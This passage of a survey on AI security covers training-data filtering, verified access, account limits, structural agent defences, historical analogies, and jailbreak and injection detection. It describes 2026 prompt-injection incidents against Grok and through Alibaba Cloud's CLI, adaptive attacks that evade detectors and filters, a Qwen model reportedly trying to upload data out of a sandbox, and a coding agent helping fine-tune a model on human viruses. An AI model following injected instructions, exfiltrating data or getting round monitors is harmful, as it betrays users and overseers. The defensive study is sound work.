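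Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and cost $47 to $79. In October 2026, AISI described the safeguard as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, which is only loosely related to the ability to cause harm.

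### Different capabilities for different users

Filtering training data may remove knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs. A developer could train one model with that knowledge and one without it, but each additional combination of subjects would require another expensive training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that produces all the combinations in one run.

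GRAM adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, always trains the virology module but only sometimes changes the shared part of the model. The modified part of each layer then computes

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the shared component and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if the component is switched on and 0 if it is off, with m₁ always 1. A virologist's account could run with the virology module on, and everyone else's with it off.

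In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM closely matched separate models trained on filtered data. Supporting five combinations took about a fifth of the training compute that separate models would need. The researchers mainly measured how well the models predicted text on each subject, which doesn't show whether the models could help with an attack. They also tried to restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning, but used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used.

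*Deep Ignorance* suggests a simpler arrangement for models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer could train one model on filtered data and give it access to a database of sensitive material only when the user is trusted.

### Verified access in 2026

OpenAI's programmes mostly change which requests a model refuses. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The programme later added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that is fine-tuned for defensive security work and refuses fewer legitimate requests.

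OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a user who asks for a working demonstration of a publicly known software flaw. GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration for a verified user, but for an ordinary user the system flags the chat or offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a computer system is affected. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that some requests stay blocked even for verified users, including requests for help with stealing credentials or breaking into other people's systems.

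OpenAI has a similar biology tier for vetted organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to describe their organisation and what they plan to do. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models can explore access to GPT-Rosalind, a separate model built for life-sciences research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another programme, in which the company sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers building defences against biological threats.

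If verified and ordinary users share a model and only the refusals differ, a jailbreak from an ordinary account can still obtain the restricted answer unless the system recognises the attack. Giving verified users a separate model is safer because no prompt sent to the public model can reach it, though this helps only with abilities the public model lacks.

Access restrictions can also delay or exclude legitimate users. Security staff dealing with an urgent flaw may have to apply for access before they can test their own systems, and a biologist working alone may not qualify for a tier meant for organisations. Verification also makes approved accounts worth stealing. Since June 2026, approved users of the cyber programme have had to use login methods that resist phishing, Pulse 2.0 reports. A stronger login doesn't help if the approved user is the attacker, or if an injection hijacks an agent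 that is already logged in.

Other developers could use the same approach for specialised scientific software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access to each tool's risk, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to check that users meet them. NTI argues that managed access also makes it easier to oversee how people use a tool.

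### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Restricting a tool achieves little if people can easily build their own version. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether coding agents could do this. The agents had to write and train their own version of a tool without internet access. They had training data, 12 hours on a modest GPU, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool.

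The three target tools were ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein sequence for a given structure; RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures; and an unnamed closed-source tool for designing molecules. The researchers scored each copy on one function, as a percentage of the original's score.

| Tool | Result with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Closed molecular design tool | All four agents averaged 99% to 101% | $12.73 |
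| ProteinMPNN | Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5%; the other agents, 77% to 92% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | No clear success | $31.24 |

Scores above 100% mean that an agent optimised hard for that one measure, not that it built a better tool. The molecular tool was scored only on whether its output described valid molecules, and their usefulness wasn't tested. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original RFdiffusion3, but it had built a lookup table of known protein structures.

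Publishing less detail would have helped only a little. On ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5% with the abstract alone and 92.2% with the full paper. An automated check found possible signs that agents drew on training data about the tool in 17 of 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, so a truly new tool might be harder to copy.

The agents also received the training data, which a real imitator would have to find. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that keeping code private doesn't guarantee control over what a tool can do, and recommend further work on controlling data. The results apply to small specialised tools, so they aren't evidence that anyone could rebuild a large model like GPT-Rosalind for $31.

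### Limits on accounts

A usage limit restricts how many requests an account can make, whatever they contain. If an automated search for a jailbreak needed 100,000 prompts, a limit of 1,000 a day would stretch it to 100 days. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in one day, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain. It also does little against someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only one answer.

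Suspension can stop an attacker sooner, but a filter or a person first has to notice something wrong. Suppose each attempt obtains the forbidden answer undetected with probability s, and gets the account suspended with probability f. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. The chance of success before suspension is

s / (s + f)

With s = 1% and f = 20%, the attacker's chance of success is about 4.8%, compared with 63% for 100 attempts without suspension. But an attacker who could open 15 accounts would have about a 52% chance even with suspension. Identity checks help by making new accounts harder to get, although stolen or borrowed identities weaken them.

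Suspending people at the first alarm would also punish many innocent users. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Waiting for several alarms or a human review is fairer, but gives attackers more attempts. These figures are illustrative, and there seem to be no published measurements of how well suspension stops determined jailbreakers.

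Account limits are weakest against the kind of attack Glukhov and colleagues describe, in which a user asks for harmless parts separately and then combines them. Thirty ordinary chemistry questions over a month would stay under any usage limit a working chemist could tolerate, and they might not trigger any alarms. Verifying the user's identity lets the developer connect questions asked on different days, so that statistical monitoring or a reviewer could find the pattern, but the user can still spread the questions across several companies' models.

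Training-data filtering can work better here if the project depends on specialised knowledge the model lacks, because splitting the request doesn't supply that knowledge. If every part is ordinary science, filtering won't help either.

### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What it assumes the attacker lacks | Main costs | Must it recognise the jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | The missing information, or the means to retrain the model | Lost knowledge for legitimate users; a new training run to change the filter | No, though it must recognise dangerous documents before training |
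| Verified access | An approved account, or another source of the same ability | Vetting, delays and refusals for unverified experts | No, if the public model lacks the ability; yes, if it only refuses to use it |
| Usage limits | Many accounts, or a jailbreak that already works | Less service for heavy users | No |
| Suspension | A way to avoid detection or replace lost accounts | Identity checks and wrongful suspensions | Yes, or at least suspicious behaviour |

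Training-data filtering comes closest to a structural defence. It has an advantage over conversation filters because most of the documents it screens were written by people who weren't trying to evade it, whereas a jailbreaker can revise a prompt after every failure. Verified access is more flexible because a developer can change who qualifies without retraining the model. A company that hosts its own model can combine the two and add account limits to slow down attackers who get past both.

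### When anyone can download the model

Much of this protection disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without an account, a usage limit or a filter on its answers. Fine-tuning can remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. The protection that remains comes from the limits of the model's own abilities, which is why filtering training data matters most for these models.

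Even when developers leave dangerous data out of a model's training, someone with little expertise can add it back. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a case involving Evo 2, a downloadable model trained on genomes. Its developers had left certain viruses out of the training data, but a person with no expertise in biology took a weekend to fine-tune it on viruses that infect humans, using Claude Code. Claude Code never refused, probably because each step looked like ordinary machine-learning work. GovAI judges the risk of misuse from this model most likely low, because other public models already outperform it.

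Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit how long restrictions on hosted models stay useful. In July 2026 AISI reported that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A company that reserves a new hacking ability for verified defenders may therefore give them a head start of only about half a year before others can download something similar.

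A developer who wants to publish weights can leave out the most sensitive abilities, for example by deleting GRAM's modules before release. Whether those abilities stay out depends largely on who can get the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some viral families from the training data had little effect on a model's skill with the others, which suggests a model can't easily make up for missing data by learning from related viruses. Restricting new, sensitive data could therefore make both fine-tuning and rebuilding harder, but it wouldn't affect sequences that are already public.

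## Whether a design can stop attacks nobody has found yet

The people who built the defences described so far knew the attacks of their time. Attackers have since found others, and they will find more after any new system goes into use. How well a defence copes depends on what is new about the attack:

- A new wording exploits a known weakness with text that nobody has used before. For example, the supplier's email might present its request for bank details as a routine audit notice.
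- A new attack class exploits a weakness that nobody has described, but still works through the model, by changing what it writes or which tools it calls. An example from 2023 is the strings of near-gibberish that made chatbots answer forbidden requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues found them by automated search and described them in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.
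- An attack outside the design exploits something the designers never considered. ForcedLeak did this to Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, because the list's authors had not allowed for a domain changing owners.

In August 2026, Willison discussed an exploit that probably counts as an attack outside the design. It involved a coding agent and succeeded even though the model never followed an instruction from the hostile website. Willison agreed with a reader that it was "more of a confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings made the exploit possible. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not help here, but the precautions in Willison's post would, such as running unattended agents in a container and keeping credentials away from them.

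The same attack can be new in different ways to different defences. A filter that reads only typed text isn't designed to catch hostile text inside an image. For a limit on the agent's network access, that text is no different from another wording of the attack, because the limit works the same way whatever the agent has read.

### A claim about every input

A test of a filter supports a claim about probability:

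Pr( harm | x drawn from D ) ≤ ε

Here x is the untrusted text, D is the mix of attacks in the test, and ε is a small number. A newly invented attack is not drawn from D, so the claim does not apply to it.

A structural defence aims for a claim of another form:

A(u, x) ⊆ P(u) for every x

where u is the user's request, A(u, x) is the set of actions the system carries out, and P(u) is the set of actions permitted for that request. For the mail assistant, P might contain reading the mailbox, reading the calendar and sending mail to the supplier.

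Suppose some text x led to an action outside P. Then either the action bypassed the monitor, or the monitor approved a call it should have refused. If neither can happen, no such x exists. This proof doesn't depend on what x contains, so it covers new wordings and new classes of attack, including those that exploit weaknesses in future models.

The claim that no message can cause an action outside the policy holds only if the set of allowed actions doesn't depend on the message. If a model can widen the policy after reading a message, as in Progent, the claim is only as reliable as the check on each change. Safety also requires that the policy allow no harmful actions, because the claim only limits which actions can happen.

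Four things can therefore defeat the argument:

- An untracked path lets information or actions bypass the monitor, as the preview feature did in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system, according to Narisetty and colleagues, one of them based on errors that an attacker could trigger.
- A wrong label makes the monitor treat hostile text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail here, because someone has to assign an origin to every header, passage and message from another agent. They found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed.
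- A faulty trusted base, such as a bug in the monitor, makes the proof's premises false.
- A permitted action can do harm. The assistant may send the supplier a false statement, or show the user a misleading summary.

Jailbreaks run into the last of these straight away. The permitted action is to answer the user, and the answer is the harm.

Tasks that have to act on untrusted text are also hard, because a useful P must include actions an attacker would like to trigger. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for such defences, and say there is no principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

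### Grossman's objection

In *AI Security will be Bolted On* (2026), the web security specialist Jeremiah Grossman argues that planning of this kind can never be enough, because defenders can't defend against techniques that don't exist yet or that they don't recognise, however much time and money they have. He names ten kinds of attack, including SQL injection, buffer overflows and return-oriented programming, and says that nobody anticipated these or hundreds of others when the underlying technologies were new. Researchers still find flaws in encryption algorithms years after their formal approval. In his account, the designers missed these problems because the research that would have warned them had not been done, not because they were careless.

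Grossman concludes that some security will always be added after a system is designed. Defenders learn which weaknesses matter from research, incident response and actual breaches, because attackers decide what to exploit. Money spent on theoretical risks is not available for the ones that cause losses. An attacker needs only one working technique and can reuse it everywhere.

This objection also applies to the all-inputs argument, because someone has to list the ways out of the system and the harmful actions, and can leave out ones nobody has thought of. Users of such a system also lose some of the agent's help from the first day, in exchange for an uncertain benefit at a time when recorded injection incidents are still few. FIDES, for example, completed far fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unprotected agent.

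### What a designer needs to know in advance

To limit a system's actions, a developer needs to list what the system can do, not the future attack techniques that Grossman rightly says nobody can list. The developer can list most of these actions because they connected the tools. The mail assistant has three tools, and it will still have only those three when people find new ways to mislead its model.

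In a test in October 2026, a sandbox blocked an upload that its builders had not predicted. The AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. As ChinaTechNews reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), the model instead looked for transfer tools on the machine and tried to upload a test string to a storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection. The report mentions no planted instruction, so an injection detector would have had nothing to find. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a second run of the same prompt produced a correct rule. But Cohere estimates that a service with 10 million turns a week might still produce as many as 100 of these calls in that time.

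In practice, Grossman recommends much the same thing. He wants defenders to find where an AI system can act, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems, and to constrain those paths "aggressively". The remaining dispute is mostly about how much defense to build before an attack has caused losses.

Whether a design can stop attacks nobody has found yet depends partly on what a developer can add later. Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent can run as a proxy around an existing agent without changing it. CaMeL requires rewriting the agent. A company could therefore add permission checks around an ordinary agent after the first incidents, but separating planning from reading at that stage would be much harder.

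SQL injection shows the danger of waiting to fix a known weakness. David C recalls that researchers described it in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults, which is the sequence Grossman describes. David C fears a repeat as developers put language models into most applications.

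Learning from incidents works when people can recover from the first ones. A shop whose support bot offers an absurd discount can cancel the offer and fix the bot, but a hospital can't take back leaked patient records. For cases like the hospital's, David C concludes that a system whose security can't tolerate the risk left after design and monitoring may not be a good use for a language model. Grossman doesn't offer similar advice in his essay, though it would fit his concern with real losses.

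### Parameterised queries

Older software offers several tests of both positions, because engineers have made claims about all possible inputs before. Jeff Forristal published the first widely known description of SQL injection in the magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. Database interfaces already supported parameterised queries, which removed the weakness but had been added largely to avoid parsing the same command repeatedly.

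Attackers spent the following years inventing ways to hide SQL from filters and to extract data from sites that displayed no query results. Filters had to change with each discovery, but parameterised queries did not, because the database engine never parses the supplied value as a command, however it is written.

Parameterised queries protect an application only if programmers use them every time, and most databases don't accept a table or column name as a parameter. In 2024 the researcher Paul Gerste reported in *SQL Injection Isn't Dead* that some client libraries, which carry queries to the database, miscounted the length of extremely large messages, so part of a value could reach the database as a separate command. Parameterised queries had failed because of a fault in their trusted base, about 25 years after Forristal's article. The libraries' maintainers could fix the fault by correcting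 the count, without anyone rewriting the applications' queries.

No remedy inside the model stops prompt injection for every input, so a claim that a defense covers every input has to be about what the agent does rather than what it writes.

### Non-executable memory

In a buffer overflow, an input too long for its allotted space spills into neighbouring memory. Attackers used this to insert their own machine code and run it. OpenBSD in 2003 and Windows XP in 2004 introduced protection that stops a program from running code in memory meant for data, which prevents an attacker's input from running directly as new code.

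Attackers began using code that was already in the program. The programmer known as Solar Designer, who had written an early version of the protection for Linux, published a way around it in 1997 that redirected a program to existing library functions. Hovav Shacham showed in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007) that an attacker could perform any computation by chaining short fragments of a standard library, a technique that became known as return-oriented programming.

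The original claim was still true, since the attacker had added no code, but it was too weak because the permitted code could do almost anything. A mail assistant with permission to run any shell command has the same problem.

*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) made a tighter claim, that a program could be restricted to jumps on a map worked out in advance. This defense limits Shacham's technique, even though it was published two years before Shacham's paper. But Carlini, Barresi and colleagues found in *Control-Flow Bending* (2015) that attackers could often still do damage using only jumps on the map, by altering the program's data. CaMeL's guarantee is also called control-flow integrity and has a similar gap, because an attacker can't change the plan but may influence the values in it.

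This history supports Grossman's point that defenses need repeated repairs. It also shows that a limit can still be useful after attackers learn to bypass it. Operating systems still use non-executable memory, and attackers still have to do extra work to get past it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Some unknown attacks use paths that nobody meant to carry information. Butler Lampson described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Suppose a customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program passes nothing to its owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program can encode data in the amount of any bill it sends its owner. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel.

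He proposed that the operating system force the program's effect on each such channel to follow a pattern chosen by the customer, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding spurious activity. Since this could be inefficient, he suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might limit its rate instead. The US Department of Defense later took this approach in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which treated a covert channel of more than 100 bits per second as fast and one below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings.

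A slow channel can still leak a small secret. At 1 bit per second, the 53 bits of a 16-digit number would leak in under a minute. Rate limits therefore protect large secrets, such as a whole mailbox, much better than they protect passwords. FIDES uses a similar bit count to determine how much an answer from untrusted text may influence a plan.

Lampson's paper counts partly against Grossman's view, because it described a general kind of leak long before most of the techniques that use it. But it doesn't identify every channel, and a claim that a system keeps a secret for all inputs covers only the channels its designer has listed.

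### Spectre and site isolation

In January 2018, researchers disclosed that computer processors can leak data. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and works ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work has already changed the contents of the processor's fast memory, and another program can detect the change by timing its own operations. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Horn and colleagues, 2019) showed how an attacker could steer the predictions so that the discarded work depended on secret data.

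Browsers had relied on their programming-language rules to stop code on one page from reading another page's data in the same process. The rules were sound under their designers' assumption that work a processor discards leaves no trace. *Spectre is here to stay* (McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), from a team at Google, concluded that such rules could no longer keep data secret within a single process on the processors of the time. Checking the rules would not have exposed the fault, because it was in the hardware.

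Chrome's engineers had meanwhile been building site isolation, which puts pages from different websites in separate operating-system processes. They were worried about ordinary bugs that let a hostile page take over its whole process. Google offered the feature to businesses in December 2017 and turned it on for nearly all desktop users during 2018. The company had early warning of Spectre, which its researchers reported to chipmakers in June 2017, but work on site isolation had begun years before.

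*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) presents the design as protection against both threats. The design helped against Spectre because it controls which data is in each process, so a page that reads everything in its own process finds little from other sites. Google estimated that it uses 10% to 13% more memory. It still relies on the operating system and processor to keep processes apart, and those needed separate fixes. *Spook.js* (Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues, 2022) showed that a hostile page could still read data from another page that Chrome counted as part of the same site.

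This is the strongest historical example of money well spent on defense before an attack appeared. The engineers didn't foresee Spectre, but they assumed that an attacker would somehow take control of a process, and they reduced what the attacker would find there. Keeping credentials out of an agent's sandbox follows the same reasoning.

### Disguised instructions, August 2026

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent date from 2025, so attacks published in 2026 are a fairer test of their designs than the benchmarks in their papers. In August the security company Adversa AI reported a way to disguise instructions on a web page. The scanner that checks an assistant's input couldn't read them, but the assistant could recover them with its own code tool and follow them.

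The attack on xAI's assistant Grok could send out the user's name, rough location and every prompt in the conversation, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Adversa told xAI about the attack on 3 June, and it still worked on 19 August. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reports that text from an untrusted page could trigger an internet-connected tool without the user confirming anything.

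The theft failed on Google's Gemini. The researchers attribute this to its code tool having no access to outside websites, though the two products differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment. The Register reports that the same disguise did get a forbidden answer past Gemini's content filters. The limit on connections therefore stopped the theft without any need to detect the attack, but it couldn't prevent harm from the text of an answer.

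The mistake was to assume that a scanner can judge everything the model will read. Glukhov and colleagues explained in 2023 why coded text undermines that assumption, and tools that run code weaken it further. Rony Utevsky, who led the research, called the comparison with return-oriented programming close, since a scanner may pass several harmless-looking pieces that become harmful only when the system combines them.

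Attacks on Gemini were succeeding less often by August, though the researchers don't know whether Google changed a filter or the model. Developers can evidently update filters to counter a published technique, as Grossman would expect. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares such fixes to putting a rail beside a dangerous bend instead of banking the road.

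### A supplier's own messages, December 2026

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that at the start of December a developer's agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for ordinary queries. After about an hour, some calls returned instructions for the agent instead of the normal reply. They told it to send back the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the agent's task and operating instructions, and a list of its tools. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

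Alibaba Cloud said the messages were meant to counter suspected automated abuse, and that it would stop returning such measures as prompts. The developer had found that the messages came over a connection with a valid certificate for the company's domain. The Hacker News points out that a certificate can confirm where a response came from, but not that its instructions are safe to follow.

Plain instructions in a tool result are the oldest form of indirect injection, but here they came from a new kind of sender, a supplier whose tool the developer had chosen to install. KIberblick's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that the data was to go to the same Alibaba domain that the tool needs to work, so a list of approved addresses would have to include it.

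No one seems to have published tests of the main structural defences against either attack. Apart from the scanner's failure in August, the verdicts below are inferred from how each defence works.

| Defence | August: disguised instructions | December: supplier's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner for incoming text | Failed | Uncertain; the text was readable but looked like an authentication step |
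| List of approved addresses | Stops the theft if the attacker's address is not on the list | Fails |
| Plan fixed before reading | Stops the theft, though a summary could still be false | Holds if the plan contains only the cloud queries |
| Data labels | Hold if the page counts as untrusted | Hold if the supplier's replies count as untrusted too |
| Sandbox without the user's files | Little help, because the data was in the conversation | Hides the email address, but not the agent's task or instructions |

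Labels are the most delicate case in December. A developer could easily mark replies from an official tool as trusted, and the integrity check would then let those replies direct the agent. The confidentiality check might not help either. In the mail example, the user's request had a label that let anyone read it, so the agent could have disclosed its task. A rule that treats all outside text as untrusted by default would have covered this supplier even if nobody suspected it.

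The drawback of that default is that agents often need to follow legitimate requests from a service, such as a demand to log in. The December messages imitated such a request by promising that further requests would work afterwards. An agent that ignored every instruction from its cloud provider would be safer, but would sometimes get stuck.

### Filters tested on unseen attacks

Some researchers argue that a filter can also recognise unknown attacks if it learns what normal use looks like instead of memorising known attacks. A common test leaves one family of attacks out of training and then measures how many attacks from that family the filter catches. A stricter version trains the filter on no attacks.

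Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, used the stricter version for models that accept both images and text. They trained a simple classifier at each layer of the model to estimate whether the model was treating an input as unsafe. The training examples were ordinary and openly harmful questions, none of them disguised as a jailbreak. The estimates from all the layers form a list of numbers, S. A second network then learned to compress and rebuild the lists produced by safe inputs. Its error on a new input is

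δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²

where Ŝ is the rebuilt list. The network has practised only on safe inputs, so a large error suggests that something is unusual, and the system flags the input if δ crosses a threshold.

The method's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on five kinds of jailbreak and three models. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. HiddenDetect, an earlier detector that also reads the model's internal state, ranged from 0.34 to 0.998 on the same tests.

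The five attacks mainly aim to change the model's final output and leave traces of the harmful request in earlier layers, which Liang and colleagues suggest is why the method transfers. A detector that looks for these traces will probably catch other attacks built the same way, but future attackers can also learn from this finding which traces to remove.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested HiddenDetect against an attacker with full access to both the model and the detector. The attacker searched for prompts that would jailbreak the model and also look harmless to HiddenDetect. The detector's catch rate fell almost to zero. On two models, 78% and 90% of attempts got an answer without being detected.

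Their own detector compares each prompt with a stored set of harmless ones at successive layers of the model. An ordinary prompt stays close to the same harmless prompts from layer to layer, while a jailbreak tends to start among harmful requests and move towards harmless ones. The detector learns the pattern of ordinary prompts and flags departures from it, again with no jailbreaks in its training data. It averaged an AUROC of 0.94 across ten attacks on Llama 2, and on another model it caught 85% of attacks when the attacker adapted to the detector.

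This is much better than HiddenDetect's result, and it is evidence that a filter can generalise to attacks it wasn't trained on. But in one test the detector wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, a hundred times the refusal rate Anthropic reported for its latest classifiers. If attempts are independent, an adaptive attacker who gets through 15% of the time needs about seven on average to succeed once.

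Leaving out families also tells less about the future than it may seem to. Suppose a detector catches all ten families in a test, and the ten are a random sample of every family that attackers will ever use. The share of families that would beat it could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

at 95% confidence. With five families the figure is 45%. Nor are the families a random sample. Researchers choose them from attacks that people have already published, many of which share methods, whereas a future attacker can study the finished detector and look for whatever it misses.

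An attack that contains no harmful request, like most prompt injections, would be even further from what these tests cover. Detectors that read the model's internal state might still have an advantage over text scanners against disguises like the one in August, because the model has to process the recovered instructions before it can follow them. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues designed their detectors for injected instructions.

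## Detecting and repairing failures of a new kind

When an attack of a new kind gets through, the damage depends on how soon someone notices and what they can still do about it. Suppose the supplier's message gets the mail assistant to forward bank details. The company running the assistant has to find out, stop the assistant, cancel its access, undo what damage it can and fix the weakness. It should also warn others who run similar systems. All of this depends on records the system made before anyone knew about the attack.

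### What to record

David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity. The logs could include the model's full input and output, its tool use and its requests to other software. A log of sent mail would show only an ordinary message from an authorised account. With the full input, an investigator can see that the assistant read the supplier's message just before it searched for bank details. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the software running an agent is a natural place to keep these records, because the agent's actions pass through it.

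David C also points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. Structural defences can therefore help detect attacks as well as block them. If the mail software blocks a message to an unknown address, it logs the attempt, whatever trick caused it. A model that ignores a planted instruction may leave no such record.

Full logs of a mail assistant amount to a second copy of the mailbox, which an attacker could also steal. Deleting them after a week would reduce that risk, but an injection that planted a false account number in the assistant's memory might not cause a loss for a month, and by then the logs that recorded it would be gone. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that preserves users' privacy as an open problem.

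### Patterns across many conversations

Someone searching for a jailbreak usually fails many times, and the search can't be recognised from any single failed message. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that their automated search needed about 660,000 requests to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and 800,000 to beat OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. Many of those requests set off the filters. At least for the OpenAI tests, the researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and they expect an ordinary account would probably have lost access. They conclude that an effective defence has to monitor batches of requests as well as single conversations.

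The simplest monitor counts alarms per account, but an attacker who spreads 660,000 requests over 10,000 accounts sends only 66 from each. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that stores each new request with related earlier ones from any account. It occasionally passes suspicious conversations to a second monitor, which judges whether they belong to a coordinated attack. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, this system caught cyberattacks more often and earlier than a standard monitor, but missed some. Harmless users also send many similar requests. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) argues that grouping requests by similarity won't stop an attacker who adapts.

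### Comparing today's traffic with harmless traffic

A two-sample test checks whether two collections of data plausibly come from the same source. A defender can use one to compare a batch of today's requests with past requests believed to be harmless. The test needs no examples of attacks, so it can in principle detect a new attack.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied this to people who send a model many requests in order to train a copy of it. Like a jailbreak search, this takes a lot of requests that may look harmless one at a time. Their detector turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes

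MMD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2 S(X, Y)

where X is a harmless batch, Y is today's batch, and S is the average similarity between pairs of requests. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If both batches come from the same source, requests are about as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set the alarm threshold, Liu and colleagues compared harmless batches with each other and took the value that 95% of the comparisons stayed below.

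They used batches of 1,500 requests and averaged the results over 14 pairings of attack and harmless data.

| Attacker's share of the batch | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector flagged 0.3% of harmless batches, probably because it averages each new score over 20 comparisons. The best rival detector at a 5% share caught 70.5% of attacks but flagged 14.2% of harmless batches.

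On a large service, an attacker's share could be far below 5%. If attack requests make up a share ρ of the traffic, the expected signal is

MMD²(mixed traffic) = ρ² × MMD²(attack traffic alone)

A tenfold drop in the share cuts the signal a hundredfold. Random variation in the score is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so the defender needs a batch about a hundred times larger to compensate.

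Suppose an attacker sends 660,000 requests in a day to a service that handles 100 million. The share is 0.66%, or about ten requests in a batch of 1,500. Matching the result for a 10% share would take batches of roughly

1,500 × (10 / 0.66)² ≈ 344,000 requests

The service has enough traffic for that. But a test this sensitive would also react to harmless changes, such as a news event or the start of the school year.

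*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* runs the comparison on the model's internal activations. On a dataset of jailbreaks, its test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The test also identifies which activation features differ, which gives an investigator a starting point.

A defender can also look only at requests that set off a filter, because the attacker's share of these is much higher. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, 100 million harmless requests a day produce about 50,000 alarms. If a tenth of the attacker's 660,000 requests set off the filter that day, they add 66,000 alarms and more than double the total. An attacker who spread the same requests over 100 days would add only 660 alarms a day, which could easily pass for normal variation.

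### Attacks perfected elsewhere

None of this helps if the attacker practises on a downloaded model or another company's service and then uses the finished attack once. Attacks often transfer between models, as Zhang and colleagues found with web agents. In that case, the defender has to notice the attack's effects, for example through an odd tool call, a user's complaint or a later check of the model's answers.

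*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that identifies jailbreaks by their effect on the model. It separates the reusable wording of a suspected jailbreak from the harmful question, combines that wording with other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. This can expose a universal jailbreak after a single use. The detector missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for blocking requests automatically, but Piet and colleagues suggest using the detector to find new threats for analysts to review. It works only if there is a way to recognise harmful answers.

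### Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Shutting down a hijacked agent may not end the attack. The operator also has to cancel the agent's credentials and check everything it saved. The Frontier Model Forum warns that injected text can spread from one agent to another. Records of what each agent read and wrote let the operator work out which other agents to check.

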